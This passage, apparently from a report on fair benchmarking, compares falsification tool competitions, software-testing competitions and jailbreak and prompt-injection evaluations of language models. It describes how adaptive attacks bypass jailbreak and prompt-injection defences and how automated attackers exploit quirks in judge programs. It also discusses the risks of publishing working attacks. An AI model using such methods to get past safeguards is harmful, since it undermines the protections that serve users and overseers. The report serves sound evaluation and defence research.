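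A stricter rule would allow only settings that a team could have written down before simulating the model. Organisers could enforce it for new problems by publishing the requirement and a description of the model, then releasing the model only after teams had submitted their settings.

The rules allowed what the ATheNA and FlexiFal teams did, both teams disclosed it, and the organisers saw no sign of dishonesty. Selective reporting is also easy to spot in the competition, because every team works from the same list of requirements and skipping one leaves a gap in the table. Teams may submit incomplete results, partly because tuning takes so long. Averaging only the filled cells will favour a team that skipped the requirements it found hardest.

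### Tools that understand the signal names

LLM-Falsifier and GLLMPro bring in knowledge through a language model instead. LLM-Falsifier's prompt contains the requirement, the signal names and the ten most recent attempts, each with its robustness value, the moment that determined it and some of the outputs. LLM-Falsifier is tuned far less than ATheNA. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used the same prompt design for all 21 requirements, and the only things they set by hand for individual problems were the input format, which they took from Ψ-TaLiRo, and the input names of the aircraft model.

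The tool found a counterexample with its first simulation in every run on six requirements, including AT1. It was much weaker on others. It found a counterexample to NN, the basic requirement for the levitating magnet, in one of ten runs within its limit of 100 simulations, whereas random search found one in every run, after 38.6 simulations on average.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues removed parts of the prompt to find out what the extra information contributes. They used a smaller model, gpt-5-nano, for these runs to save money. The table gives the mean number of simulations in successful runs, with the number of successful runs out of ten in brackets.

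| Requirement | Numbers only | Names and requirement added | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 25.2 (9) | 1.4 (10) | 1.2 (10) |
| AT6b | 60.2 (5) | 50.7 (9) | 9.3 (10) |
| AT52 | 7.3 (10) | 8.7 (10) | 6.5 (10) |
| CC3 | 14.7 (10) | 1.0 (10) | 1.0 (10) |
| CC5 | 12.0 (10) | 59.0 (5) | 29.0 (7) |

Names help most when they suggest a simple extreme, such as full throttle on AT1. On AT6b, where the car has to gain speed while its engine stays slow, most of the improvement came from feedback about the outputs. On CC5, a more complicated requirement about the chasing cars, the names seem to have misled the model.

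GLLMPro's results are similar. It keeps the original signal names and is just as quick on AT1, but with the fixed format it needed an average of 161 simulations for AT54, the fourth-gear requirement, compared with 47.9 for random sampling. On CC5 it succeeded in seven of ten runs, averaging 250.9 simulations, while random sampling succeeded in every run, averaging 37.4.

This help takes time and costs money. On the transmission model, LLM-Falsifier took 82 seconds per step with its main model, gpt-5-mini, and 4.4 seconds with gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model that anyone can download. The smaller model was nearly as good on AT1, with a mean of 1.1 simulations, but never broke CCx, which gpt-5-mini broke in every run. The whole evaluation cost roughly $100 in fees, even with the limit of 100 simulations.

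Reading signal names is a legitimate use of domain knowledge. Engineers know what a throttle does, and ATheNA's team wrote the same fact into its score for AT1 by hand. The advantage should carry over to any project whose signals have informative names, but it should be smaller when they have names like x17, as Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues acknowledge.

### Reasoning or memory

A language model might also succeed on the first attempt because its training data included the answer. The competition's models and many papers about them have been public for years. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues do not report a test for this.

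The paper quotes some of the reasoning that gpt-oss-20b wrote before it broke AT1: "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed." A model could write that sentence whether it had worked out the answer or remembered it. The main results also come from a different model, whose full reasoning OpenAI does not reveal.

LLM-Falsifier's failures are better evidence of whether it memorised the benchmark. AT51, AT54 and the steam condenser requirement are as public as AT1, and other tools have broken all three, but LLM-Falsifier broke none of them with its main model. A tool that had memorised the answers should not fail so consistently where they are hard to guess, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the whole benchmark, though it may still have read more about AT1 than about the other requirements.

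Removing the names does not settle the question either. Without them, gpt-5-nano still broke AT1 in nine runs out of ten, and random search could not do this even with 1,500 simulations per run. The reduced prompt apparently still gives the range of each input, and a range of 0 to 325 is unusual enough that the model could have recognized the benchmark from it. A more ordinary explanation for the result is that language models try extreme values early.

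AT1 is a poor requirement for detecting whether a tool has memorized the answer, because a tool that reasons about the problem would also choose full throttle. Changing the speed limit would not help much, since full throttle would still break a limit of 110 instead of 120. A limit of 121 might have no counterexample, because full throttle reached only 120.2. A useful change has to make the old answer wrong. For example, a tester could require that the car's speed at 20 seconds never lie between 60 and 65. Breaking this requirement takes moderate throttle, so a tool that recalls "full throttle" will fail on its first attempt.

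| Change to the problem | Tool that reasons from meaning | Tool that remembers the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| New names with the same meaning, and new units | Little change | Gets worse |
| Neutral names such as x1 | Gets worse | Gets worse, unless the formula or ranges give the benchmark away |
| A requirement that the old counterexample does not break | Little change | Begins with the old answer |
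| An unpublished model with informative names | Does well | Has no advantage |

Switching to neutral names is the least useful of these changes, because it may make both kinds of tool perform worse. The synthetic models SB1 to SB5 have the same drawback. An unpublished model with informative names gives the clearest result. Engineering companies have many such models but may not want to share them.

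Memorization will become harder to rule out as benchmark solutions are published. The 2026 competition report includes ATheNA's recipe for breaking AT51, with throttle values of 35%, 0% and 50%. If a language model trained after 2026 breaks AT51 at the first attempt, it may be reproducing the recipe from its training data.

### Attacks scored on familiar goals and targets

Mazeika and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of fitting when they designed HarmBench. They set aside 100 behaviours for development and 410 for testing, and prohibited tuning attacks or defences on the test behaviours or on others with the same meaning. They also called for judges that the attack had not used during its search, because several earlier papers had scored attacks on the same measure the attacks optimised. Attacks can also become fitted to a judge unintentionally, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests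 that weak judges account for some of the reported gains of attacks such as Best-of-N.

The rule relies on trust, since anyone can read the test behaviours. Researchers can also mix the two parts by accident. HarmBench's 200 standard text behaviours come from both parts, so a study that scores attacks on all 200, as He and colleagues did, includes goals that developers were allowed to tune on. An attacker model's training data may also include prompts that worked on these goals, which raises the success rate, and a developer may have trained the target model to refuse these exact goals, which lowers it.

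Testing an attacker on new goals shows how much of its skill is general. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* trained an attacker on one set of goals and tested it on another. Its success rate rose by 51 percentage points on the familiar goals but by only about 8.5 points on the new ones, from 20.87% to 29.35%.

Part of the difference may come from the scoring. A language-model judge scored the familiar goals using the same kind of marking scheme that had supplied the rewards in training, while programs from garak, an open-source testing toolkit, scored the new goals by checking for specific signs of the behaviour. On some new goals, both the trained and the untrained attacker scored zero because the software that writes the attacker's instructions had changed the goal to something the garak program didn't check for. Scoring both sets of goals in both ways would separate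 the effect of new goals from the effect of a new scorer.

Results on new goals can also be used for tuning. The 29.35% is from the version that did best on a separate validation set. Another version, trained against the target Qwen3-8B, reached 37.8% on the new goals. A reader who quotes 37.8% because it is higher has used the new goals to choose a version, so the figure no longer estimates that version's performance on unseen goals.

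The same experiments show signs of overfitting. Three passes through the training data gave the best results on familiar goals, but success on some new goals peaked earlier. In preliminary experiments, the team rewarded an attacker directly with a garak program's verdict on a single goal. The attacks became simpler and more often exploited quirks of the program.

Developers can also choose a target that suits their method. TAP and Best-of-N each came out ahead on a different target, so a paper introducing either one could report only the target where its attack won, without saying anything false. Having someone else choose the test targets after the attack is finished would prevent this.

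### Defences fitted to known attacks

If a benchmark uses fixed attack prompts, a developer can block those prompts and get a perfect score without making the model safer against other attacks. Researchers guard against this with adaptive attacks, which they adjust to each defence. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) traces the practice to earlier work on adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that mislead a classifier. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that a family of defences seemed robust only because of faulty evaluation, and in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues made adapting the attack to the defence a requirement.

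Researchers have now made the same correction for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used stronger adaptive attacks to bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers had reported attack success rates near zero on fixed tests for several well-known prompt-injection defences that later failed. The paper warns that researchers still rely largely on fixed tests for a newer class of defences, which control an agent's actions from outside the model.

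Sometimes a small adjustment to an attack is enough to change the result of an evaluation. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to the attack originally used to evaluate a defence called Circuit Breakers, and their modified attack succeeded every time on both released models. The original result applied to one version of the attack, but readers could easily have mistaken it for a property of the defence.

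*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on several defences for Qwen3-4B. Fixed attacks had low success rates against the defences that resisted them best, but adaptive attacks on those defences succeeded up to 50% of the time. The gap probably overstates the effect of adaptation, because the study used 420 cases for the fixed attacks and, to save money, a "vulnerable subset" of 40 for the adaptive ones. If those 40 were easier to attack, the choice of cases explains part of the gap.

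A fixed attack may reveal little even before anyone adds a defence. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates attacks adapted to each defence, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time on an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5, so every defence tested on that model started with a rate close to zero. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found similar results on newer models, where 50,000 attempts with fixed disguises succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. These figures are good evidence that the old disguises no longer work, but they don't show much about how well attacks that change in response to the target would do.

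However, adaptive attacks are sometimes weaker than fixed ones. *AutoDojo* restored a substantial success rate against most defences that had stopped the fixed attack, but did worse than the fixed attack against some weak defences. A developer who ran only the adaptive test would have underestimated the risk in those cases.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, recommends testing defences on held-out attacks as well, because a defence can become fitted to the attacks used to train it. In an early example from HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to resist GCG, a string-adjusting attack. GCG then succeeded 5.9% of the time against it, compared with about 30% against the next most resistant model. The training helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR and TAP, in which a language model writes the prompts.

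Neither test detects a defence that benefits from the evaluation itself. *0%, 45%, or 99%* kept the attack, prompts, defence and judge the same and changed only the text that evaluators placed in one internal field the defence could read. Depending on that text, there was a significant benefit in three of four comparisons or in none. A stronger attack would not have exposed the problem. Evaluators also have to check that a defence has access only to the information it would have in real use.

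Designers fit adaptive attacks to the target on purpose, and whether that is a problem depends on what the evaluation is meant to show. A developer who wants to know whether a defence holds needs the best attack anyone can build against it, however much tuning that takes. A researcher who wants to rank attack methods has to give each of them the same opportunity to adapt. The researcher can let every method adapt to the defence on one set of goals, within the same budget, and then score it on another set.

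### Held-out items, fixed settings and tuning budgets

Held-out items are the most direct protection, provided they really differ from the items used for tuning. ATheNA's developers wrote the same score for all four requirements on low-revving cars and changed only its weight, so a tool tuned on AT6a would already be largely tuned for AT6b. In falsification, holding out whole models makes more sense, for instance tuning on the transmission and testing on the chasing cars. With only seven established models, the results would be rough. Secret items also become less useful each time they are used, because developers can use each published score to decide what to try next.

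Another remedy is to use the same configuration for every item. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues, 2023) reports that ARIsTEO entered the competition from 2020 to 2022 with the same settings for every requirement, mostly the defaults of the tool it builds on.

Keeping ARIsTEO's settings constant unexpectedly helped to explain a change in its results. The tool broke CC4 on the first simulation in all 50 runs in 2020 and in none in 2021. Since nobody had changed the settings, they could not have caused the difference. Nejati and colleagues traced it to a requirement that the team had written the wrong way round in 2020, and to simulations that were too short. If the team had retuned the tool every year, they might have attributed the change to new settings.

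A tool run with default settings may do badly on a problem that a small adjustment would solve. ARIsTEO never broke AT1 over three years. Default settings also aren't necessarily neutral, because developers who have worked with a public benchmark for years may have chosen defaults that suit it.

A third remedy is to permit tuning and count it. Each team would get a fixed number of simulations or target calls for development and would publish how many it used alongside its final result. This would suit FlexiFal, whose trials are easy to count. Random sampling should get the same total, so a tool that uses 2,000 simulations for tuning and 75 for the search would compete with 2,075 random attempts. But nobody can count what ATheNA's engineers learned from earlier competitions or what GPT-5 read in training, so a counted budget works best with unfamiliar models.

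### Why practitioners tune their tools

The main argument for tuning is that practitioners do it. An engineer who has to test one braking system will adjust the tool to that system, using everything they know about it. A ranking based on default settings may therefore put a flexible tool below a rigid one that the engineer would never choose. ATheNA was built so that engineers can add their own knowledge, and testing it without any would leave out the feature it was designed to provide.

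This is a good reason to allow domain knowledge, but it does not justify every kind of tuning in the competition. FlexiFal's developers looked for the smallest batch that still found a counterexample. An engineer can't do that on a new system without first finding a counterexample, and by then the search has succeeded. Reverse-engineering is more realistic, but an engineer who does it doesn't know whether the system has a failure to find, while the competition's teams can look up which requirements other tools have broken.

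Tuning of this kind is more useful when an engineer tests successive versions of the same system. Settings that worked on last year's controller may save many simulations on this year's. A benchmark could measure that benefit by letting teams tune on one version, counting the tuning runs against a budget, and scoring them on the next version.

Language models already come in such series, and the settings may not carry over well. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, a simple attack that makes one attempt at persuasion succeeded 0.42% of the time on Fable 5 and 7.63% on a minor update of the same model. On the update, its success rate was within one percentage point of that of a full tree search, which uses far more compute. A team that had chosen its attacks by testing them on Fable 5 would probably have dropped this one before the update on which it became useful.

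## Who runs the comparison and whether others can repeat it

A tool's developers know best how to set it up, but they also gain most from a high score. Competitions have dealt with this in two ways. In ARCH-COMP's falsification category, each team runs its own tool and submits the results. In Test-Comp and SV-COMP, which compare tools that analyse ordinary computer programs, the organisers run every tool.

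### Teams that run their own tools

ARCH-COMP's teams agree on the problems, then run their tools on different hardware and software. Khandait and colleagues also accept partial entries and results from an earlier year.

Abate and colleagues, who help to organise ARCH-COMP, argue that letting teams set up their own tools shows each tool in its most suitable configuration. An organiser who ran an unfamiliar tool with default settings could make it look worse than it is. Running every tool centrally would also be hard, because nearly every tool in the field has its own way of describing models and requirements.

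The main risk is that nobody checks the teams' work. Abate and colleagues report that they have never had a case of cheating, but that several lucky results came from modelling or specification errors. Participants can see one another's submissions, so experts look closely at surprisingly good results. However, the validator can't confirm how many simulations a tool needed.

Khandait and colleagues name no winner for 2026. The tools work in very different ways, and none had a clear advantage over all the others. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) explains that the organisers of another category also decline to rank tools because its problems are so diverse. The workshop audience does vote for a winning tool in each category, according to Abate and colleagues, but the vote follows no scoring rule that others could apply to the tables.

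### Organisers who run every tool

Test-Comp compares tools that generate test inputs for C programs. Beyer reports in *Evaluating Tools for Automatic Software Testing* (2026) that the 2026 edition had 16,217 tasks and 21 tools. Ten of the tools were entries from earlier years that the organisers ran again without the developers' involvement.

In 1,895 of the tasks, the tool has to find an input that triggers a known bug. It gets one point if a validator runs the program on that input and reaches the bug. In the other 14,322 tasks, it has to make the program take as many of its branches as possible, and its score is the share of branches covered, from 0 to 1. Every run is limited to four processor cores, 15 gigabytes of memory and 15 minutes of processor time. The organisers validate each set of inputs five times, with different programs and settings, and count the highest score, so a tool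 is less likely to lose points because of a quirk in one validator.

SV-COMP's tools have to decide whether a program meets a requirement. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, list 36,402 tasks for C programs alone, with these scores:

| Tool's answer | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The program meets the requirement | +2 | −32 |
| The program violates the requirement | +1 | −16 |

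One wrong proof therefore cancels 16 correct ones. A tool that reports a violation earns its point only if a separate program confirms the evidence, and many proofs need confirmation too. ARCH-COMP has no penalty for wrong answers. FalCAuN's 49 unconfirmed counterexamples to AT6b in 2021 lowered its validated count, but under SV-COMP's rules, that many false alarms would have cancelled the points from hundreds of correct answers.

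Central runs make processing times comparable and let teams without large computers take part, but they take a lot of computing. Test-Comp's final round used 5.3 years of processor time, or 18 years including trial runs. Even so, each tool had only about one final run per task, compared with ten in ARCH-COMP. Luck on single tasks mostly averages out over thousands of them, but it can still decide a close result.

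Running tools centrally does not prevent teams from tuning them to the test problems. SV-COMP's 2026 tasks were in a public repository, although Abate and colleagues describe the competition's problems as unknown to participants in advance. During a training phase, teams could also submit new versions repeatedly and see how each one did.

Organisers may also have ties to a competing tool. One member of SV-COMP's organising committee represented CPAchecker, which came first in a main category in the official results (SV-COMP, 2026). There is no sign of favouritism, and the organisers publish the tasks, tools, scripts and results so that outsiders can check them, which makes them much easier to trust than an evaluator who kept that material secret.

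### What a ranking can hide

Test-Comp gives its two kinds of task equal weight in the overall score, although there are far more branch tasks. These were the four highest overall scores in 2026:

| Tool | Bug tasks (maximum 1,895) | Branch tasks (maximum 14,322) | Overall (maximum 16,217) | Official rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuSeBMC | 1,486 | 8,237 | 11,024 | 1 |
| KLEEF | 1,413 | 8,282 | 10,735 | None |
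| FDSE | 1,103 | 8,121 | 9,319 | 2 |
| Fizzer | 1,123 | 7,967 | 9,317 | 3 |

FDSE beat Fizzer to second place by two points out of 16,217. The equal weighting makes a point on the bug tasks worth about 7.6 points on the branch tasks. If a bug point were worth eight branch points, Fizzer would have come second. Fizzer also used about a quarter less processor time, but the organisers use time only to break exact ties.

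KLEEF has no rank because its developers did not actively take part that year. It still did better than the official winner on the branch tasks and would have come second overall. Someone choosing a tool therefore needs the full results table as well as the list of medals.

First place is much more secure, because FuSeBMC had the highest score among the ranked tools on both kinds of task and would have won with any weighting. A ranking also gives developers public credit for taking part. Without an official ranking, authors can make their own, as LLM-Falsifier's developers did when they counted first places by their own rule. Organisers who rank tools could avoid false precision by declaring a tie when a small change in the weights would reverse the order.

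### Containers and licensed software

A container packages a program with the other software it needs, so that it runs the same way on another computer. In 2019 the organisers of the ARCH workshop asked every category to submit its tools in containers. Ernst and colleagues report that this was infeasible for falsification because each container would have needed a full MATLAB installation with its add-on toolboxes. MATLAB is commercial software, and they did not know whether they could get enough licences to run the tools on shared servers. *ARCH-COMP19 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (Johnson, 2019) lists 21 tools that took part in that year's check, and only one of them, FalStar, was a falsification tool. It passed, but its developers had supplied scripts without a container.

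The repeatability check is now largely automatic. *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (Holzinger and Ladner, 2026) describes a website where teams upload a tool with instructions for building its container. A server runs the tool and shows the team the results and a log of any errors. The team can fix mistakes and try again, and the system then archives the package with its results. All 11 entries passed in 2026, but none came from the falsification category.

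The server also lets the organisers test tools on secret problems, which they have tried in the linear systems category. Holzinger and Ladner point out that outside users lack the developers' expertise and tend to keep the default settings, so teams that run their own tools may get better results than an ordinary user would.

Khandait and colleagues plan to consider models written in Python, which would avoid the need for MATLAB licences. GLLMPro would still be a problem because it relies on GPT-5, a hosted model that can't be packaged in a container with the code. If OpenAI withdrew that version, nobody could repeat the experiment exactly.

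Even an archived tool can change. Test-Comp stores its tools on Zenodo, a public research archive, and Beyer had assumed that published files there were permanent. Zenodo now lets users edit or delete files within 30 days of publication, so Beyer proposes recording a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents.

### Rebuilding attacks from papers

Researchers who compare attacks on language models usually run all of them, so they need working versions of other people's methods. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses three AI agents to produce these versions automatically. The first reads a paper and writes a detailed plan, using the original code if available. The second writes the program. The third compares the program with the plan line by line and sends back corrections, for a limited number of rounds.

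The system then tests the attack under the paper's own settings. If the success rate is more than ten percentage points below the published one, another agent looks for the cause and tries once to fix it. Building an attack took 28 minutes on average.

The team rebuilt 30 attacks, 22 of which had official code. On average, the new success rates were only 0.26 percentage points above the published ones. That figure makes the match look closer than it was, because rates that were too high cancelled out rates that were too low. Ignoring the sign, the average difference was 5.7 points. Eighteen attacks came within five points of the published rate, and these six were more than ten points away:

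| Attack | Published rate | Rebuilt rate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 88.0% | +20.0 |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 64.4% | +16.4 |
| JailExpert | 76.0% | 90.0% | +14.0 |
| ReNeLLM | 58.9% | 72.4% | +13.5 |
| SCP | 91.8% | 80.0% | −11.8 |
| ISA | 72.0% | 56.0% | −16.0 |

Much of the typical difference could be due to chance. Many of the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests tests on 50 goals. If every goal had an 80% chance of success, two runs of the same code would differ by about six points on average. They would differ less if some goals nearly always succeeded and others nearly always failed.

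The correction step also raised the average, because it applied only to attacks that scored too low. It was used on six attacks and cut their average shortfall from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without that improvement, the overall average would have been about 1.5 points below the published rates. Nobody applied the same step to SATA-MLM, which scored 20 points too high. Fang and colleagues attribute its gain partly to more persistent retries, so the rebuilt version may be a better attack than the published one. A fair check would investigate large differences in both directions.

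### Rivals at default settings

Suppose two teams develop equally good attacks. Each attack meets 50% of goals with its default settings and 65% after a week of tuning. If each team tunes only its own attack, each will report that its own leads by 65% to 50%. Both sets of numbers are correct, but the 15-point lead comes entirely from tuning.

Authors can bias a comparison toward their own method without being dishonest. They know their method well, so they notice when it isn't working properly and fix it. When a rival's method does badly, the result fits what they expected, so they have less reason to look for a mistake.

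A competing method can also score badly because the researchers running the comparison had to rebuild it from an incomplete description. Fang and colleagues measured this effect by building each of five attacks twice. The average success rate was 66.5% when they used only the paper and 86.3% when they also used the official code, mostly because the code supplied small details that the papers had left out. For an attack called GTA, the code added 48.6 percentage points, so a new method could easily appear to beat GTA when it had only beaten a poor copy. The five attacks were not a random sample, and the average gap may be smaller for other attacks.

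An attack's original settings can also handicap it on newer models. Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using the same goals and judge throughout and each attack's default settings. TAP had met 86% of goals on GPT-4o in the earlier test but met none on GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 may resist TAP, or TAP may need different settings for a newer model. If a paper compared this result with that of a new attack tuned on GPT-5.1, readers could not tell how much of the new attack's lead came from its method rather than the tuning.

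ARCH-COMP largely avoids this problem because each team sets up its own tool. So do Test-Comp and SV-COMP, where the organisers run each tool with options its developers chose. Before announcing the results, the SV-COMP organisers also ask participants to inspect them. Researchers could do the same for an ordinary paper by sending rival developers the settings and results before publication. If the developers don't reply, the researchers can at least confirm that each rival method reaches roughly its published rate under its original settings, then give every method the same amount of tuning.

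### Why results for hosted models age

A provider can change a hosted model without warning, so an attack that worked in March may fail in April for reasons unrelated to the attack. In the red-team study of Anthropic's Fable 5 mentioned earlier, one simple attack succeeded 18 times as often after a minor update. The researchers knew about that update, but if a provider made such a change silently, two careful laboratories could get very different success rates and have no way to explain the difference.

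The provider may also add instructions that users can't see, or filters that block certain prompts and answers. A tester who receives a refusal may not know whether it came from the model or a filter. This matters because the provider can replace a filter overnight, and someone who uses the same model through another company may not encounter that filter.

ISA had the largest shortfall of the rebuilt attacks, with a 16-point gap remaining even though its code seemed to match the original method. Fang and colleagues think the gap probably comes from small undocumented details, such as message formatting, the default limit on answer length and the behaviour of a particular provider.

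Random sampling also adds variation. Fixing the random seed helps if the provider supports it, but Fang and colleagues warn that hosted models' answers may still vary.

Testers can reduce the effect of silent changes by running the tools in a random order over the same period. If they test one tool in March and another in April, an update between the two looks like a difference between the tools. They can also send a fixed set of prompts at the start and end of the experiment, but this detects only large changes. With 100 prompts and a success rate of about 30%, the rate has to change by around 13 percentage points to stand out from random variation.

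### What to log

Once a provider withdraws a model, others can no longer rerun the comparison on it, but they can still use the logs to check the published analysis and answer new questions about the old responses.

| What to keep | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Every prompt and full response, including failures | Applying a new judge or success criterion, and drawing curves of success against attempts |
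| Model name and version, provider, and time of each call | Looking for silent changes |
| System instructions, sampling settings and length limits | Setting up the target in the same way |
| Error messages and any notice that a filter acted | Separating blocked requests from refusals by the model |
| The judge's version, instructions and individual verdicts | Estimating and correcting the judge's errors |
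| Code, settings and random seeds for each tool, with a hash of the files | Rerunning the exact version that the authors tested |
| Tokens used by each model | Recalculating costs in another unit |

Jailbreak Foundry saves much of this automatically, including the settings, the costs and a record for each goal. Storage is rarely a good reason to keep less. An experiment with 11 attacks, five targets, 200 goals and 100 calls per goal produces at most 1.1 million responses, which take up roughly two gigabytes at about two kilobytes each.

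Failed attempts are as important to keep as successful ones. If a team saves only the best response for each goal, nobody can later calculate a one-shot rate or find successes that the judge missed.

### Whether to publish working attacks

Publishing everything would make results easiest to check but would also help people who want to misuse the models. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their system could make known attacks easier to reproduce and run on a large scale. They call for responsible release but don't specify what that involves.

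How much publication helps an attacker depends on what is already available. All 30 attacks in Jailbreak Foundry came from public papers, and most had public code, so the main added risk is that an attacker could conveniently run many of them through one program. Publishing a new attack that works on a widely used model is more dangerous, especially if the exact prompts and harmful answers are included.

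Withholding the code gives some protection. In the test of five attacks, versions built from the papers alone succeeded about 20 percentage points less often than those built with the official code. But the paper-only versions still met about two-thirds of the goals, and attackers can also use AI agents to build them. If a paper describes a method in full, keeping the code private may delay misuse but not prevent it.

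Authors can instead give the model's developer time to fix the weakness before they publish. This works when the developer can fix it quickly, but models with downloadable weights will remain vulnerable wherever people keep using the old version. Authors can also publish the code and the results for each goal while sharing successful prompts and harmful responses only with vetted researchers. Outsiders could then check the arithmetic, and the vetted researchers could check the judge. But someone has to decide who qualifies, and independent researchers without a well-known employer may find it hard to get access.

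A trusted evaluator could run private attacks for their developers and publish only the results, using secret goals and giving every tool the same budget. This would resemble SV-COMP's central runs, but SV-COMP requires tools to be public and under a licence that lets anyone reproduce the results. Mistakes are harder to find without that openness. In 2021, ARCH-COMP's validator wrongly rejected some correct results, and the organisers could trace the fault because they had the submitted inputs.

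Some safeguards would work without making the attacks public. Each team could inspect the logs for its own tool, and a second evaluator could repeat a random sample of the runs. The evaluator could also publish a hash of every tool and log file on the day of the test. If the files later became safe to release, anyone could confirm that they were the ones behind the published results. The choice of evaluator matters because a company that sells the target model benefits from low attack success rates, while one that sells red-teaming tools benefits from high ones.

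## What a standard for adversarial testing of AI models should specify

If evaluators agreed on what to measure and publish, they could compare results without relying on one another's private choices. As of late 2026, standards bodies and governments are working towards such an agreement, but most of their documents either let the tester choose the numbers or exclude adversarial testing.

### Standards and guidance in late 2026

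The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are jointly preparing two documents on adversarial testing of AI. One of them, Part 7 of their series on testing AI, covers red teaming of any AI system. *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), lists the planned contents, including attack vectors, methods for planning a test and procedures for reporting findings. The entry shows that the project was registered in April 2025 and is at an early stage.

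Part 8 of ISO/IEC 42119 covers red teaming and benchmarking of systems that take in text and produce text. ISO lists it as an approved project with a draft from a working group. Singapore proposed the standard, and its agencies expect it to make results more reproducible and comparable, according to IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). But BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, the proposal that the British standards body put out for comment, describes a qualitative standard with no figures such as a minimum number of prompts, so two testers could both follow it even if one used 50 prompts and the other 5,000.

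The US standards institute NIST published a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide as voluntary and limited to automated benchmarks, with guidelines for other kinds of evaluation to follow. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, Japan, the UK and the US, built on that draft. The network's *Best Practice* (2026) excludes red teaming, even when it is automated, but some of its advice would still help red teamers, such as checking an automated grader against human verdicts on a representative sample. A newer NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), helps organisations design tests for their own needs. Such tests may suit each organisation well, but their results will rarely be comparable.

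The International Network notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result reflects what the test measured and not a flaw in the test, and external validity means that it also holds under real conditions. Evaluators could accept all three requirements and still disagree about how many attempts an attacker should get. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) is one early attempt to automate the collection of evidence for the code.

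MLCommons, an industry consortium, has the most detailed procedure. Version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark first sends a model 1,200 unmodified requests from 12 risk categories. An evaluator language model labels each response as violating or not. An attack generator then turns each request into several attack prompts, and the same evaluator labels the new responses. The score is the difference between the two results.

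| Document | Success criteria | Budget | Repetitions | Judge accuracy | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 (proposal) | Qualitative guidance | No figures | No figures | No figures | Coverage, in qualitative terms |
| International Network (not for red teaming) | Defined in advance, same for every model | Tester weighs cost against precision | Tester chooses | Check against human verdicts | Varied items |
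| MLCommons v0.5 | Violating or not, under a written rubric | Set by the attack generator | One response per attack prompt | One calibrated evaluator for all models | Results by risk category and attack type |

Even the MLCommons procedure leaves room for interpretation. It defines the violation rate as a share of responses, which can be far lower than the share of requests on which some attack works. If each request has ten attack prompts, each with an independent 10% chance of success, the violation rate is 10%, but at least one attack works on 65% of requests. The difference score can also mislead on its own. Suppose one model violates the policy on 40% of plain requests and 45% of attack prompts, and another does so on 1% and 20%. The first model has the smaller difference, 5 points rather than 19, although it violates the policy more often on both plain requests and attack prompts. MLCommons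 publishes all three values, so readers can spot such cases.

MLCommons also warns that the evaluator makes too many errors for high-stakes use. Version 0.7 of the benchmark later introduced a method that starts from a taxonomy of attacks (MLCommons, 2026), and the version 1.0 results described earlier followed. All these versions grade models, so a tester who wants to rank attack tools would still have to add rules for budgets, tuning and baselines.

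### Claim, success criteria and aggregation

A minimum specification must start with the claim the test is meant to support. A success rate alone can't show that one tool is better than another, because that also depends on what the tools cost and what their users need.

The claim needs a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Chouldechova and colleagues divide it into three parts: the success criteria, the distribution of goals that the test items come from, and the conditions under which the attacker works. The conditions include whether the attacker can develop attacks on the target itself or must develop them on another model and hope they transfer. A developer could still assume a weak attacker, such as one who gives up after five attempts, but readers are more likely to notice and criticise that assumption if it is written down.

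Testers must also write down the success criteria before the test, along with the judge's error rates for each tool and target. Without them, the choice of judge alone can change a success rate fourfold. Harm depends on context, so any written rule will misclassify some answers, but testers can find and count those errors. A bigger danger is that testers choose a rule because software can apply it easily. The International Network warns that automation can favour what machines can score well over what the evaluator wants to know.

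The report must then state how it combines several responses into one result. At a minimum, it should give both the one-shot rate, which measures how often a single attempt succeeds, and the best-of-k rate, which measures how often at least one of k attempts succeeds. After testing prompt injections that hijack AI agents, NIST similarly concluded that testing several attempts may give a more realistic result, and that results for individual tasks can reveal differences hidden by the average. Authors could still emphasise whichever rate makes their tool look better, but if they publish the number of attempts and successes for each goal, readers can calculate the others.

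Each rate also needs a confidence interval. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), gives the example of a model that succeeds on 83 of 100 tasks, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. A model that succeeds on 87 would not be clearly better. NIST's *New Report* introduces AI 800-3, which gives further guidance on benchmark statistics.

### Budgets and baselines

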